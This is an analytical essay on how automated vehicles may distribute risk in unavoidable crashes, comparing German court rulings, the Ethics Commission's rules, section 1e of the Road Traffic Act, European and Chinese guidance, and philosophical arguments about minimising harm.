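In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed after the authorities met his demands. After this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent the attack.

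The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck this section down for two reasons. The constitution does not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency, and it makes human dignity inviolable. Passengers and crew on a hijacked aircraft cannot influence what happens to them. The court held that a state which shoots them down to protect people on the ground treats them as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others".

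The court also rejected the argument that the passengers would die soon anyway, because a life deserves the same protection however short it will be. It called the idea that passengers consent to this fate by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only means that the constitution allows.

The court also counted uncertainty against the law. A pilots' association told it that interceptor crews can see little of what is happening on board the other aircraft, so an order to shoot would rest largely on speculation. The court found it inconceivable to authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that the court would have rejected the law even with better information.

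The court took a different view of an aircraft with only attackers on board. They created the danger and can end it by turning away, so shooting them down holds them responsible for their actions and does not treat them as objects. Falling debris might still kill someone on the ground. The court did not forbid shooting for that reason, but it required officials to consider this danger in each case and not to shoot if debris was certain to hurt people in a densely populated area. Even under this strict view of dignity, exposing an innocent person to some risk differs from deliberately killing them.

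The ruling applies to the state, not to car manufacturers. But a law requiring vehicles to kill one person to save five would face the same objection, because the state would be authorising the killing.

### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 experts to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Their chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, and the members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, of which the ninth deals most directly with unavoidable accidents:

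- The vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Another rule puts human safety above animals and property. The Commission recognised that damage to property can hurt people, for example if a tanker spills its oil or a city loses power. It adopted the rule anyway because vehicles could not yet predict such consequences, and a simple rule would prevent more harm in most cases.

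The Commission also thought that software could not choose between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical dispute. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide, based on the particular circumstances, that the driver was not to blame. It seems hard to extend that excuse to engineers, who have months to consider what the vehicle should do.

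### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce the number of injuries, because a vehicle that swerves towards one person to avoid five does both. The Commission tries to reconcile the two by considering the time when engineers write the software, before anyone knows who the victims will be. It argues that programming the vehicle to minimise the number of victims could then respect human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Even the people who later died would have had a reason to want this programming. The Commission compares it to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows which few people it will harm.

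Suppose a town of a million people has ten accidents a year in which a vehicle must either stay on course and kill five people or swerve and kill one. Always staying on course would kill 50 people a year, while always swerving would kill 10. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions, swerving lowers each person's yearly risk of being killed this way from 50 to 10 in a million.

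But suppose the single victims all come from the 100,000 residents who usually walk alone, and the groups of five all come from the other 900,000. Swerving still saves 40 lives a year, but it raises the lone walkers' risk from zero to 100 in a million while lowering everyone else's from about 56 in a million to zero. The Commission's argument gives the lone walkers no reason to accept this policy.

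The condition "in equal measure" is therefore important, but it is probably too strict if taken literally, because someone who rarely leaves home gains less from safer traffic than a commuter does. A more practical version would require that nobody's risk increase. Even this could rule out some ordinary driving. For example, a vehicle that shifts within its motorway lane away from a truck and towards a small car protects its own passengers but raises the risk to the people in the small car.

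### When the vehicle can tell whom it will hit

Not knowing who the victims will be when a policy is adopted can't be enough to justify it. The Commission says its argument differs from the hijacking case because nobody can identify the victims when the software is written. But parliament did not know who would be on a hijacked aircraft when it passed the Aviation Security Act either. The court still struck down the law allowing the air force to shoot, even though it might have lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack.

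What the decision-maker knows when acting seems to matter more. A doctor who gives a vaccine usually doesn't know whether it will harm the patient. If a test showed that it would kill a particular child, the benefit to everyone else would not justify giving it to that child. A vehicle's sensors can work like such a test. A planner that estimates a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian is in much the same position as the doctor without a test, but an estimate of 95 percent effectively identifies the victim. The pedestrian's name is not needed for this, just as the defence minister would not have needed a passenger list.

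The Commission noted in 2017 that no vehicle could yet reliably assess the consequences of an accident. Its argument relied partly on this limitation, so it becomes weaker as prediction improves.

Between these extremes, the rules do not specify when exposing someone to risk becomes sacrificing them. In Nyholm and Smids's truck case, swerving to save five passengers might give the pedestrian on the pavement a 1, 10 or 90 percent chance of dying. Most people would probably see a 90 percent chance as a sacrifice and might accept a 1 percent chance. Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects beforehand or by what then happens to them.

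The Commission's position on liability has a similar weakness. It regards every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, but would not hold manufacturers liable if they had done everything reasonable to minimise the risk. It compares such a death to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. But unlike that airbag, which has malfunctioned, a vehicle that swerves into one person to avoid five may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

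### Passengers and people already in danger

The Commission describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. The car can drive over the cliff, killing the person inside, or continue towards the children. According to the Commission, nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, so the vehicle need not always put its user last. But the Commission also holds that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. If the children count as uninvolved, the two principles together do not produce an answer, because the car may not hit the children and its only alternative is to kill a passenger who has no duty to die.

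The Commission could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger. Suppose a vehicle can't stop before it reaches three pedestrians crossing side by side, but can steer so that it hits only one of them. Steering puts nobody new at risk, and the Commission thought it might be reasonable to require the option that would kill the fewest people. It recommended further study.

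This exception would have to be narrow to fit the court's ruling. Everyone on board a hijacked aircraft and at its target is already in immediate danger, and shooting it down may well result in the fewest deaths. One possible difference is that the vehicle in the pedestrian example would have hit that person anyway, so steering is not a new attack on them. The Commission does not make this argument, which works only if the software knows that all three would otherwise be hit.

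### What section 1e requires

In 2021 Germany added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. It applies to vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas, and it requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce damage
- considers the importance of different legal interests when damage to one or another is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority
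- does not give people different weights based on personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), contains the wording and the reasons for it. The government wanted to follow the Ethics Commission and gave age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It decided against rules for particular dilemmas because any list would have gaps. According to the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the Road Traffic Act was still the legal basis for automated vehicles in 2026.

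Section 1e does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims against one another or the protection of uninvolved people. A duty to reduce damage seems to favor hitting one person instead of five, but the constitutional right to dignity may forbid it. In its reasons for the provision, the government refers to that right but does not resolve the conflict.

The ban on using personal characteristics also seems to apply only in dilemmas, where danger to life is unavoidable. A car that can wait behind a cyclist is not in a dilemma, so its planner might not breach this clause by giving people over 70 less weight when deciding how closely to pass, although other laws could prohibit this. Cars make such decisions far more often than they face dilemmas, so this is a large gap.

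The Munich planner's harm scale gives death and a broken thigh bone the same value, although German law treats life and bodily integrity as separate interests. A manufacturer using this scale would struggle to show that its vehicles give human life the required priority.

Compliance is also hard to check. The manufacturer must declare that its vehicle meets the requirements, and the German government planned to accept this declaration for a transitional period where authorities could not yet run their own tests. Owners must store 13 kinds of data after events such as accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. The list includes speed, acceleration and the software version, but does not specifically mention the planner's weights or the options it rejected. An investigator would need those to find out whether age had affected the choice.

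### The European recommendations

Bonnefon and colleagues, the expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020, start from ordinary driving when they consider dilemmas. Three of their 20 recommendations concern how vehicles should divide risk.

The first recommendation is that automated vehicles should reduce physical harm, and that no category of road user should face more risk than with human drivers. Manufacturers would have to demonstrate this against an objective baseline. The fifth is that vehicles should also correct existing inequalities. Cyclists and pedestrians already face more danger than people in cars, so vehicles may have to behave differently around them to protect them equally. The experts base this on justice, and want vehicles to adapt to vulnerable road users instead of expecting those people to adapt to new dangers.

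The sixth recommendation treats a dilemma as an extreme case of normal risk management. The experts doubt that regulators can specify exactly what a vehicle should do in an unavoidable crash. They would accept behaviour that "emerges organically" from how the vehicle continuously distributes risk, as long as that distribution aims at better safety and more equality between categories of road users.

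This has a practical advantage over a separate set of rules for dilemmas. The software does not have to recognise the moment a dilemma begins, and a small error near that moment can't switch it to a completely different policy. It also directs public scrutiny to the much more common decisions about speed and distance.

The recommendations still leave difficult choices open. Human driving is an easy baseline for a very safe fleet to beat. Waymo's cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65. A company with the same record could let that number triple to 27 to protect its passengers slightly better, and cyclists would still be safer than with human drivers. Comparing each vehicle with the best alternative software would prevent this, but almost any software leaves somebody worse off than some alternative would.

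Equal protection also depends on the unit used to measure risk. Suppose cyclists have ten times as many serious injuries per kilometre as car occupants, and average 15 km/h while cars average 50 km/h. Per hour, the cyclists' risk is three times as high. A policy that equalised the risk per hour would still leave cyclists with more than three times the risk per kilometre of car occupants.

A deeper problem with the sixth recommendation is that a risk formula that works well at low probabilities may produce a choice that many people would reject at high ones. The behaviour that "emerges" from a formula also depends on the weights someone chose. In the truck case, a planner that minimised total harm would swerve into the pedestrian even if he was certain to die, because five deaths are worse than one. The experts might accept this as the result of a fair distribution of risk, but the German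 Commission forbids sacrificing an uninvolved person.

### China's guideline and other Asian texts

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued an ethics guideline for driving automation on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, the guideline covers research, development and use, and the ministry published it through a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee.

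Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, explains in Wang (2025), *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, that under the guideline vehicles should minimise harm to humans as far as possible in unavoidable accidents and extreme conditions. Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that the priority on human life covers people inside and outside the vehicle.

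This is closer to minimising total harm than the German rules are. Wang mentions algorithmic discrimination and the need for interpretable software among the guideline's concerns, but doesn't mention a ban on offsetting victims against one another. "Minimise harm" could mean the lowest total harm, the fewest deaths or the lowest risk to the person in most danger, and these can lead to different choices.

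The guideline also divides responsibility by level of automation. Human drivers are responsible when they use driver assistance. For vehicles that drive themselves only under certain conditions, responsibility may fall on the driver, the developer or the manufacturer. At full automation, the driving system is generally "the primary responsible entity". This is odd, because software can't compensate a victim or explain why its designers chose a certain weight.

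China has since produced extensive and more detailed regulation. The 2026 entries in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) include a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with nine articles on automated vehicles, and guidance from the Supreme People's Court on compensation after crashes. The guidance allows judges to order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete crash data. As summarised there, these texts cover testing, data and liability, but not the choice between victims.

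The Chinese legal scholar Cai Mengjian (蔡孟兼, 2022) had already reached a conclusion close to the German one in *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析*, an article on criminal law and collision dilemmas. Cai argues that necessity does not justify killing an innocent road user, but that it can justify killing the person who caused the danger. Where an innocent road user would be killed, the vehicle may only take evasive action that minimizes any harm to its own users. Cai also thinks that passengers can be expected to bear some of the danger, which the German Commission is more reluctant to demand.

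In Japan, IATSS draws a similar distinction in its guidelines, which are not an official text. In its example, someone suddenly runs into the road. The vehicle can brake and hit that person, swerve into a wall and endanger its passenger, or swerve onto the pavement and endanger a bystander. IATSS would give priority to the passenger and the bystander because neither took the risk. In its view, the system's creator should not be criminally responsible if the person in the road died.

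### What a planner may take into account

The German texts clearly exclude age and sex in dilemmas. They are less clear about other information that a planner might use.

| Information | Ethics Commission's rules | Section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | Forbidden | Forbidden as a weight |
| Frailty | Forbidden | Forbidden as a weight, according to the government's reasons |
| Helmet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
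| Number of people | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Not mentioned |
| Responsibility for the danger | Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | Not mentioned |

Even the ban on using age is hard to apply, because age affects how badly a collision is likely to injure someone. Suppose a car must hit one of two people, and the harm would be 0.8 for a person of 80 and 0.5 for a person of 20. A planner that gives everyone's harm equal weight, but includes age in its injury model, would hit the younger person. The manufacturer could argue that it used age only to predict the injury, not to value the life. The result would still depend on age, so the Commission's rule against "any distinction" would exclude it. The wording of section 1e leaves more room for the manufacturer's argument. The safest course is to leave age out of the injury model in dilemmas,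 as the Munich planner does, although this underestimates the older person's risk.

A helmet may not count as a personal characteristic, because people choose whether to wear one. But the main reason against using age also applies to helmets, since using either would make people targets because of something about them. A planner that steered towards motorcyclists with helmets would also put them at greater risk because they had protected themselves. Regulators could easily settle this by naming protective equipment in the rule.

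The most disputed case is whether to consider the number of people at risk. Under the Commission's reasoning, a manufacturer could include that number in a general risk formula if this lowered everyone's risk, but could not use it to justify steering into a particular bystander. A single cost function does not capture this distinction, so the manufacturer would need an additional constraint, such as a limit on the risk that the vehicle may transfer to anyone outside its original path.

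Responsibility is not a personal characteristic in the way age is, and both Cai and IATSS would consider it. But the hijacking ruling only partly supports the Munich planner's discount. The Federal Constitutional Court was considering people who intended to kill and could stop at any time, whereas a child who runs after a ball intends no harm and can't undo the mistake in the last second. The court also argued that hijackers can clear up a misunderstanding by landing, but a pedestrian has no time to explain that another car forced them into the road. These differences support a small discount at most, and none for children, but a vehicle that exempted children would have to take age into account.

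### The rules in the cyclist example

In the cyclist example, the wide pass carries a risk of 20 per 100,000 for both the passenger and the oncoming driver, and 12 for the cyclist. The close pass lowers the first two risks to 4 each but raises the cyclist's to 42. The German rules for dilemmas don't apply because the car can wait. But the Commission also wants vehicles to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, this would mean always waiting, since the cyclist's risk is then only 3. If the principle is used only to choose between the two passes, it favours the wide one.

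A policy of passing close fails the Commission's test for general programming unless nearly everyone divides their time between being the passenger, the oncoming driver and the cyclist in much the same way. Passing close has the lower total risk, 50 instead of 52, so a person who was in each role equally often would be slightly safer if every car did it. But anyone who was the cyclist in more than about 35 percent of these encounters would be less safe, and someone who only ever cycled would face a risk of 42 instead of 12.

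To apply the first European recommendation, suppose human drivers expose the people in the two cars to a risk of 15 each and the cyclist to 25. Automated cars that always passed close would make cyclists worse off, while always passing wide would make people in cars worse off. If the automated cars passed wide in three quarters of these encounters and waited in the rest, the average risk would be 15 for people in cars and 9.75 for cyclists, so neither group would be worse off. The recommendation can therefore limit how often a vehicle overtakes as well as how much room it leaves.

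The rules differ more in an emergency. Suppose the automated car is already passing the cyclist wide when the oncoming car speeds up, and the automated car must hit one of them. Hitting the oncoming car causes a harm of 0.4 to each of two people, or 0.8 in total, while hitting the cyclist causes a harm of 0.6 to her. Minimising total harm therefore means hitting the cyclist, which would fit one reading of China's guideline. Section 1e forbids the planner to consider her age but doesn't specify which collision it should choose.

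The Commission's protection of uninvolved people seems to favour the cyclist, since she did nothing to cause the danger. But if the oncoming driver did not cause it either, both options harm an uninvolved person. If the driver sped up deliberately, Cai's argument would favour hitting the oncoming car, though the passenger would still be hurt.

Under the sixth European recommendation, the weights the planner uses in normal driving would also determine what it does in the emergency. If its cost function combines average risk and inequality, the car passes the cyclist wide instead of close in normal driving whenever the weight on inequality is more than about one thirtieth of the weight on average risk. In the emergency, the same formula spares her only if the weight on inequality is more than half the weight on average risk. A planner that weights inequality one tenth as much as average risk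 would therefore give her plenty of room in normal driving but steer into her in the emergency. Regulators who want to know how a vehicle treats cyclists would have to test it in both situations.

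## Philosophers' objections to minimising total harm

When the automated car must hit either the cyclist or the oncoming car, a planner that minimises total harm hits the cyclist, because the harm to her is 0.6 and the two people in the cars would suffer 0.8 between them. Many philosophers think this reasoning leaves out something important, but they disagree about what. Some of their objections are reasons to use a different formula, and others are reasons against deciding by formula at all.

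### The utilitarian case

Utilitarians give everyone's injuries the same weight, whoever owns the car. If a fleet meets this emergency 1,000 times, always hitting the cyclist causes about 600 serious injuries, and always hitting the oncoming car causes about 800. Anyone who prefers to hit the oncoming car has to justify about 200 more serious injuries.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that even self-interested people would choose the lowest total harm if they did not know whose place they would occupy. Someone with an equal chance of being the passenger, the oncoming driver or the cyclist faces a risk of 0.2 if the car hits the cyclist (a third of 0.6) and about 0.27 if the cars collide (two thirds of 0.4). On this view, minimising total harm is a fair agreement rather than a sacrifice of the few to the many.

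Utilitarians do not have to build a planner that adds up harms. Keeling distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a method for making decisions. If planners often misjudged the risks of swerving, and a car that always braked hurt fewer people, a utilitarian would choose that car. Poor estimates are therefore no reason to reject the goal of minimising total harm, though they are a reason to change the software.

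### Losses that fall on different people

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat a whole society like a single person, an objection philosophers call the separateness of persons. It makes sense for someone to endure a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But when a car hits a cyclist to spare two other people, their benefit does not compensate her for her injury.

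In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his. Kauppinen applies the same idea to driving in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* He thinks a driver forced to choose should set off a rock slide that will destroy a thousand parked cars without hurting anyone, rather than risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm.

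A planner that adds up all costs and benefits can reach the opposite conclusion. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth £15 and a serious injury costs £250,000, then saving two seconds for each of 40 million passengers outweighs one serious injury. Many people would reject this trade. In workshops and surveys described by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British transport charity, there was broad support for the principle that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time or reduce cost.

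However, people constantly accept such trades. The philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out in 1997 that few people think governments must keep lowering speed limits, even though doing so would save lives and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience.

Kauppinen adopts a compromise inspired by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in which harms count only if they are serious enough compared with what others stand to lose. Damage to cars does not count against an injured arm, but similar injuries can be added together. If a driver must hit either one innocent person or three, Kauppinen thinks the driver should hit the one.

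The compromise does not clearly protect the cyclist in the emergency. Harms of 0.4 are probably close enough to her 0.6 to count, and two of them add up to 0.8. A stricter view, which compares people only one at a time, would protect her because nobody else faces as great a harm. But that view would also let a car seriously injure any number of people to spare one person a slightly worse injury.

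A cost function can approximate the compromise. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a case in which a vehicle must cause either a harm of 1 to one person or a harm of 0.2 to each of five people. The total harm is the same either way, but their equality and maximin principles both favour hitting the five.

Suppose a planner gives equal weight to the average risk and the worst harm, all the harms are certain, and nobody else is present. Then no number of people who each suffer a harm of 0.5 or less can outweigh one person who suffers a harm of 1. If the smaller harm is 0.6, eight people are enough. The planner thus adds up comparable harms and disregards small ones, much as Kauppinen wants. This works only if the collisions are about equally likely, because the worst-harm term ignores probability.

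### Killing and letting die

Minimising harm also ignores how the harm comes about. Keeling cites Philippa Foot's comparison between a trolley driver who can steer away from five workers and kill one, and a surgeon who can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. The numbers are the same, but most people would allow only the driver to act. Foot argues that the driver must kill either one person or five, while the surgeon must either kill one or let five die, and that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help.

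An automated vehicle that will hit someone whatever it does resembles the trolley driver. Geisslinger and colleagues note that its software actively computes every trajectory, so there is no preset course to leave unchanged. Foot's distinction therefore gives no reason to hit more people rather than fewer in this case.

The distinction does matter when the danger comes from something other than the vehicle. In Keeling's example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd, an automated vehicle could save the crowd by driving into the motorcyclist. Keeling discusses a principle of Frances Kamm's that would forbid this, because hitting the motorcyclist is the means of saving the others. The same principle can permit a vehicle to turn away from five people towards one, because turning would save the five even if the other person were not there.

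Utilitarians can reply that patients would avoid hospitals if surgeons killed people for their organs, so the practice would do more harm than good. Similarly, people might refuse to share the road with vehicles that deliberately rammed motorcyclists. But this reply makes the objection to ramming depend on whether the public finds out, and most people would presumably object to ramming even if it were kept secret.

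### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

A dangerous act can wrong someone even if it ends well, as when a driver speeds past a school and no child steps out. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson criticises accepting a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it, because the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. He starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

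Ordinary driving can meet this condition, because two drivers who endanger each other both gain the freedom to travel. Cars also endanger a cyclist when they overtake her, but if she never uses a car she gains much less in return, unless she benefits in some other way, such as from faster ambulances or cheaper deliveries.

Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes wide agreement that automated vehicles will significantly reduce injuries and deaths. Hansson holds that reducing the total number of injuries and deaths is not enough to justify the risk to each person.

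Hansson's condition is difficult to apply because it requires deciding what to compare each person's situation with. A cyclist may be safer among automated cars than among human drivers, but less safe than on a street without cars, so the same fleet could meet the condition under one comparison and fail it under the other. If the condition required every person to benefit from every change, almost any new road or bus route would fail.

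Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues more specifically that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor thinks even people who would divert the trolley should accept this rule, and bases the argument on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. The rule protects bystanders, but almost every swerve imposes some risk on others, so in practice the rule needs a threshold for acceptable risk.

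### Judging before or after the event

Some philosophers base morality on what people could agree to, so they want policies to be justifiable to each person. They disagree about whether to judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to the victims.

Johann Frick defends the first view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children would die, but it may still be the better prospect for every child. Frick therefore thinks that choosing it is justifiable to each of them.

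Sophia Reibetanz argued for the second view in 1998. She held that if we know a policy will seriously harm someone, that person has a complaint based on the full harm, even if nobody yet knows who it will be. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child who limps, so this view favours the first vaccine.

The two views have very different consequences for a fleet. Suppose overtaking saves a passenger 20 seconds and gives a cyclist an additional one-in-50-million chance of a serious injury. Judged beforehand, that risk may seem reasonable, since people take similar risks for their own convenience. But a billion such manoeuvres will seriously injure about 20 cyclists. If each injury counts in full against a delay of 20 seconds, the cars may never overtake.

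Judging a policy only by what happens to its victims is a serious problem because it would lead to sweeping bans. Elizabeth Ashford has made a similar point about air travel, which will predictably kill some people on the ground. Judging a policy by people's prospects beforehand avoids such bans. It also helps to answer Norcross, because a higher speed limit can improve everyone's prospects even though some people will die as a result.

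But a policy can improve everyone's prospects and still be unjustifiable. Suppose researchers pick one person by lottery for fatal medical experiments that will save many others. This might raise everyone's chance of survival, but once the lottery has picked someone, the researchers cannot justify the experiments to that person. Frick therefore divides a policy into steps and requires each step to be justifiable when it is taken.

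It is unclear how to apply this test to an automated vehicle. Engineers make their decisions before anyone knows who will be hit, and nobody makes a new one when the vehicle swerves towards a pedestrian. The policy may pass the test if only the programming counts as a step, but it may fail if the swerve counts too. A good reason to count the swerve is that a company could otherwise make an unjustifiable act acceptable by automating it.

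The disagreement is easier to see when some people never ride in automated vehicles. The table shows invented figures for a country where 4 million people ride in them and 1 million only walk.

| | Rider's yearly risk per million | Walker's yearly risk per million | Serious injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 40 | 240 |
| Policy A | 20 | 45 | 125 |
| Policy B | 25 | 30 | 130 |

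Policy A has the lowest total harm, and Harsanyi's self-interested person would choose it because its average risk is 25 in a million, compared with 26 under Policy B. But it makes walkers less safe than they were with human drivers. On Frick's view, each walker can object that Policy A raises their risk by 15 in a million compared with Policy B, while each rider can object that Policy B raises theirs by only 5 in a million compared with Policy A. Each walker's objection is stronger, however many riders there are.

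Judging the policies after the event does not help the walkers. Either policy leaves some people seriously injured, and their complaints are about equally strong. If the choice between equal complaints depends on how many people have them, Policy A is again the better choice. Walkers therefore have more reason to support Frick's view, although it would lead to five more injuries a year.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

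Rawls used the same device as Harsanyi, a choice made without knowing one's own position, but reached a different conclusion. He thought people would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. Derek Leben turned this idea into an algorithm for collisions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains it with a car that must either brake, and still hit four pedestrians, or swerve into a wall. The software compares everyone's chance of survival:

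| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone has under each action and picks the action where that chance is highest. It therefore brakes, although this leads to almost three more deaths on average than swerving. If the pedestrians had a 1 percent chance of survival and the passenger 5 percent, it would swerve. A small error in these estimates could determine whether the car sacrifices one person or four.

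When the lowest chances of survival are equal, the software compares the next lowest. Leben's original rule set aside all the tied values at once, so a choice between killing one person and killing five could end in a coin toss. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) drops that rule because it treats outcomes of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) as equally good, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. The new version sets aside only one tied value from each option, so it saves the larger group when the deaths are equally certain.

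According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Keeling's *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) raises three challenges to the original algorithm, based on imagined cases. One is that survival probabilities cannot distinguish a high chance of a minor injury from a low chance of a major one. A path on which someone has a 99 percent chance of survival but will certainly lose both legs would rank above one with a 98 percent chance of survival and no other injury.

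Another objection is that Leben's algorithm gives too much weight to the person who is worst off. Suppose one path gives a passenger a 10 percent chance of survival and 20 pedestrians a 99 percent chance each. A second path raises the passenger's chance to 11 percent but lowers each pedestrian's to 12 percent. The algorithm picks the second path, although this raises expected deaths from 1.1 to 18.5.

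Leben can reply that any rule produces some counterintuitive results if software follows it consistently. But this result is also hard to defend as a self-interested choice. Someone who might be any of the 21 people would give up a large chance of survival in most positions to gain one percentage point in a single position. In 1975, Harsanyi made a similar criticism of Rawls using the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. A person who cared only about the worst possible outcome would have to take the bad job.

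In his book, Leben also applies the principle to ordinary path planning. Suppose hitting a cyclist would cause a harm of 10 to the passenger and 80 to the cyclist, on a scale up to 100. A utilitarian planner scores that path at 90, Leben's at 80 and a selfish one at 10. If hitting a wall would cause a harm of 85 to the passenger alone, the utilitarian planner would choose the wall and the other two would hit the cyclist.

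Leben predicts that a utilitarian algorithm might lead to fewer collisions overall and that his maximin algorithm might lead to fewer fatal ones. Maximin's poor results in the Munich simulations offer little support for this, but the simulations did not test his algorithm directly because, unlike the Munich version, it also takes the likelihood of a collision into account.

If Leben's rule alone governed the cyclist example, the car would always wait. Leben avoids this by weighing the goal of reaching a destination against the danger of each path, and he accepts that a strong enough goal could outweigh an obligation. The car can then move, but someone again has to decide how much danger a quicker journey is worth.

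### People who created the danger

Neither total harm nor the lowest chance of survival depends on how people came to be in danger. In Kauppinen's main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Minimising harm means hitting the man. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong because the students' recklessness created the danger.

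Kauppinen claims only that the students have lost the right not to bear this particular risk, not that they deserve to be hurt. They lose this right only if they acted voluntarily, could have known they were creating a danger, and had a reasonable alternative. In a second example, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign onto an open road. They could not have known about the danger, so they keep their full rights, and he thinks the driver should steer towards the single pedestrian.

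He defends the distinction by comparing a lost gamble with plain bad luck. It seems unfair for a bystander to suffer the consequences of someone else's gamble. Following Scanlon, he adds that people who had a real opportunity to avoid a danger have less reason to complain when it harms them. Utilitarians can accept part of this, because protecting careless people by shifting harm to others could encourage carelessness. However, students racing home from a party may not think about incentives.

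The main practical difficulty is judging fault within a second. The students and the marathon runners behave almost identically in front of the vehicle, and differ only in what they know and why they act. Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future software can make such judgements.

The Munich planner accounts for responsibility by discounting a person's risk. To match Kauppinen's verdict and protect the single pedestrian, it would have to discount the students' risk by more than two thirds, assuming each collision would be equally harmful. If it then misclassified the marathon runners as reckless students, it would hit three innocent people instead of one.

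Kauppinen suggests that human drivers could take over where collisions with people are likely, even though this would probably cause more accidents overall. This seems unwise in a city. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so handing control to people would probably injure many innocent pedestrians in order to judge fault correctly in a few emergencies. The driver would also have only a moment to recognise a marathon runner, work out what had gone wrong and steer.

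Kauppinen's argument also applies to passengers. Suppose a well-maintained automated car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine with its user. The user did nothing blameworthy but, unlike the sunbather, chose an activity that can endanger others. Kauppinen concludes that the programmer should direct more of the risk towards the user. Since the difference in responsibility is small, he suggests a lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking the user's life and a one-in-five chance of risking the sunbather's.

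The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that this user behaved like every other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame without making it fair for someone else to bear the harm. His reply is plausible for an adult who could have taken a train. It is much weaker for passengers who had no reasonable alternative, such as a child or a disabled person who could not travel any other way. In ordinary driving a lottery is unnecessary, because a small change in speed or lane position can give the passenger a larger share of the risk.

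### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Minimising harm can also penalise people for being careful. In Goodall's example of two motorcyclists, a car that minimised harm would hit the one wearing a helmet. Leben's algorithm would do the same, because the rider without one is less likely to survive. Any rule that steered a car towards vehicles with better safety ratings would have the same fault.

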